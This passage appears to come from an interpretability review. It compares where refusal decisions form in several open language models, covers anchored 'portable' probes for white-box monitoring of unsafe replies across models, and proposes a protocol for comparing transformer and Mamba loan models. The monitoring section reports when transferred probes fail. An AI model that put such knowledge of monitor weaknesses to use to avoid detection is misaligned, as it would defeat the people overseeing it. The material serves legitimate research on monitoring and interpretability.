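OLMo's refusals seem to depend on harm and little other moral content, while Llama's draw on moral content broadly. Qwen lies in between, but its result is unresolved with only 19 pairs of requests. The OLMo result is also less firm than it appears in the first row, because it comes from 42 pairs and a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal had a confidence interval that included zero. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, was not tested this way. Its refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than other moral directions (cosines of 0.49 and 0.13), but this is only a correlation.

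The models also differed in when their decision to refuse was settled. Llama's was largely settled before layer 16, the first layer the study measured. OLMo's and Qwen's could still be changed at the corresponding stage. GPT-OSS's could change during its written reasoning, in 7 of 7 test cases in one direction and 6 of 10 in the other.

One apparent difference between Llama and OLMo depended on the choice of layer. Let $a$ be how far the refusal signal moves when the exchange adds harmful content, and $r$ how far it moves when the exchange removes it. The published values fit the formula

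$$\text{asymmetry} = \frac{a - r}{a + r}$$

At layer 16, adding harm had an effect in Llama ($a$ = 0.142), but removing it had almost none ($r$ = 0.014), which gives an asymmetry of +0.82. At layer 12, the asymmetry was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, and Llama's confidence interval included zero. The layer 16 result came mostly from measuring after Llama had decided, rather than from a special property of its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson notes that layer 12 was also only one of several reasonable choices.

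Comparing these four models can't show that architecture causes any of the differences, because they also differ in size, tokeniser, training data and type of training. They behave differently too. Llama refused 9 of 10 harmful requests in one test, while OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe ones in another. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models whose refusals draw on more content commit earlier, but three clear cases are too few to separate this pattern from the effects of the models' other differences.

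### Portable probes

A probe that worked unchanged in both loan models would avoid some of these difficulties. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, built such probes by describing each example through its relation to a fixed set of other examples, which they call anchors. They joined the states from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and measured its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor:

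$$R(x) = \big[\text{angle}(g(x), g(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \text{angle}(g(x), g(a_k))\big]$$

With 300 anchors, every example becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The method would reduce both the transformer's 131,072 numbers and Mamba's 229,376 to 300. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another.

This solves a real problem. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, yet ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance, while anchored probes transferred well. The table compares anchored probes trained on the target model with probes trained on another model, chosen without using labels from the target. The scores are AUCs multiplied by 100:

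| Task | Trained on the target | Trained on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option in quiz questions | 93.7 | 89.6 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 81.8 | 78.0 |

Probes trained on one model sometimes failed completely when transferred to another. On maths, a transferred probe scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model's own states reached about 78.5. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the second model lacks the information.

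A successful transfer does not prove a shared method either. Two models may place the same quiz questions near each other because the questions have similar wording. A probe on angles from an ordinary text-similarity model would be a useful baseline. Bakker and Louizos also predicted which option each model would choose, with transferred scores of at least 98. But they read the state just before the answer, where a probe may only detect the letter the model is about to write.

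For the loan models, the main limitation is that joining all the layers removes the information about where a model combines the evidence. Anchored probes can also run on a single layer, but then the researcher has to match layers between models again. The models in these tests were also all transformers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that one direction accounts for a large share of the variance in transformers' residual streams, while Mamba spreads its variance more evenly. That difference could change the typical angles between examples enough to make a probe's threshold unreliable. Portable probes are useful for testing whether two models organise applications similarly, but researchers still need to match sites.

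### A comparison protocol

The researcher first checks whether the two loan models behave alike by running both on all four versions of each application and comparing their decisions and decision scores. If one model does not use repayment at all, there is no combination of cues to compare. Where the models disagree, it helps to report results both for all applications and for those with the same pattern of decisions, because the matched subset alone could contain mostly easy cases and hide a real difference.

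Each model should receive the same text, with the same instruction and order of cues. When the tokenisers differ, the researcher has to locate sites by their place in the text, such as the end of the employment sentence, because the fifteenth token may fall in a different word in each model. Chat models also add their own template tokens at the end, and the decision may appear there.

The researcher should next match sites in the two models by function. Two reference points could be the first layer where a newly trained probe reads a single cue with close to its best accuracy at any layer, and the first layer where exchanging the cue's signal changes the decision. These might be layers 6 and 18 in the transformer and layers 9 and 33 in Mamba. The researcher can then compare what happens between the two points in each model. Matching layers by relative depth is a reasonable second alignment,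 and any result that appears under only one alignment should be reported with that caveat. For memory, the counterpart of the transformer's stored keys and values is Mamba's carried state, not its layer output.

To give the probes equal capacity, the researcher can divide each model into eight parts, with four layers each in the transformer and seven in Mamba, and compress every part to 64 numbers within the training groups. The cumulative probe then has between 64 and 512 features in both models. The 64 numbers should also have equal variance, because a penalty on large weights otherwise makes it harder to use a weak signal beside a strong one, and the spread of variance differs between the architectures. Compression by variance may still discard a cue, so repeating the analysis with random projections is worthwhile. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found similar accuracy in transformers and Mamba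 when they limited probes for factual relations to the same number of dimensions.

Each model also needs its own floor and ceiling. Suppose one model approves half of the applications and the other approves 90%. The first model's decisions contain 1 bit of information, and the second's contain 0.47 bits. A gain of 0.3 bits is then 30% of the available information in the first model and 64% in the second, assuming a floor of zero in both.

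Uncertainty is harder to estimate, because resampling the applications shows only how much the result depends on the applications. One transformer and one Mamba are only a single example of each architecture. When Li and colleagues trained models to track permutations, changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. To count as an effect of architecture, a difference should therefore be larger than the differences between several training runs of the same architecture. Training several 8-billion-parameter models is expensive, so training small models with multiple seeds may be the only practical way to check this.

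The last step is to make the same intervention in each model, which takes some care. Replacing the state at one token of the employment sentence leaves a transformer free to read the other tokens. Replacing Mamba's carried state after that sentence changes everything the layer remembers. A fairer starting point is to replace all the stored information about the sentence in both:

| | Transformer | Mamba |
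|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Keys and values at every token of the sentence | Carried state and recent convolution inputs at its end |
| Where | All layers | All layers |
| Donor | Same application with the other employment record | Same application with the other employment record |

If the two records take up the same number of tokens, this full replacement should have exactly the same effect as changing the sentence in the text, so it also checks that the intervention works. The researcher can then replace one part of the network at a time and report its effect as a share of the full effect. A block of layers that produces 60% of the full effect in both models plays a comparable role in each, even if their decision scores have different scales.

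### Which conclusions carry over

Some conclusions hold up better than others under this protocol:

| Result | Comparable between models? |
|---|---|
| Both cues become readable before a combined verdict | Yes, if the same probes show that order in each model |
| Weakening the employment signal lowers the decision score | Yes, if the direction holds across sites and training runs |
| The probe reaches 90% in one model and 80% in the other | No, because the floors, ceilings and readable forms may differ |
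| The verdict peaks at layer 18 in one and layer 33 in the other | No, because the layers differ in content and number |
| A later state adds 0.30 bits in one and 0.20 in the other | No, unless the available information is also the same |

An easy label will usually pass a threshold at an earlier layer than a hard one, so two models may show the same order of labels just because some labels are easier than others. A difference in order under equally strong probes is a better reason to think that the models process the evidence differently.

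Reporting bits per token adds another problem, because the value depends on the tokeniser. If one sentence provides 6 bits about the next, that is 0.5 bits per token when the next sentence has 12 tokens and 0.4 when another tokeniser splits it into 15. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used language models to measure how much one speaker's words help predict another's. In conversations about donating to charity, they found 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the listener and 0.05 in the other direction. They report that their key findings held across three language models with two architectures. The difference is large enough that its direction should stay the same with another tokeniser, but the value of 1.70 might not.

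The sign of a small effect can depend on where in the model it is measured, as it did for Llama's asymmetry. Measuring Llama only at layer 16 and OLMo only at layer 12 would have given opposite signs for the two models.
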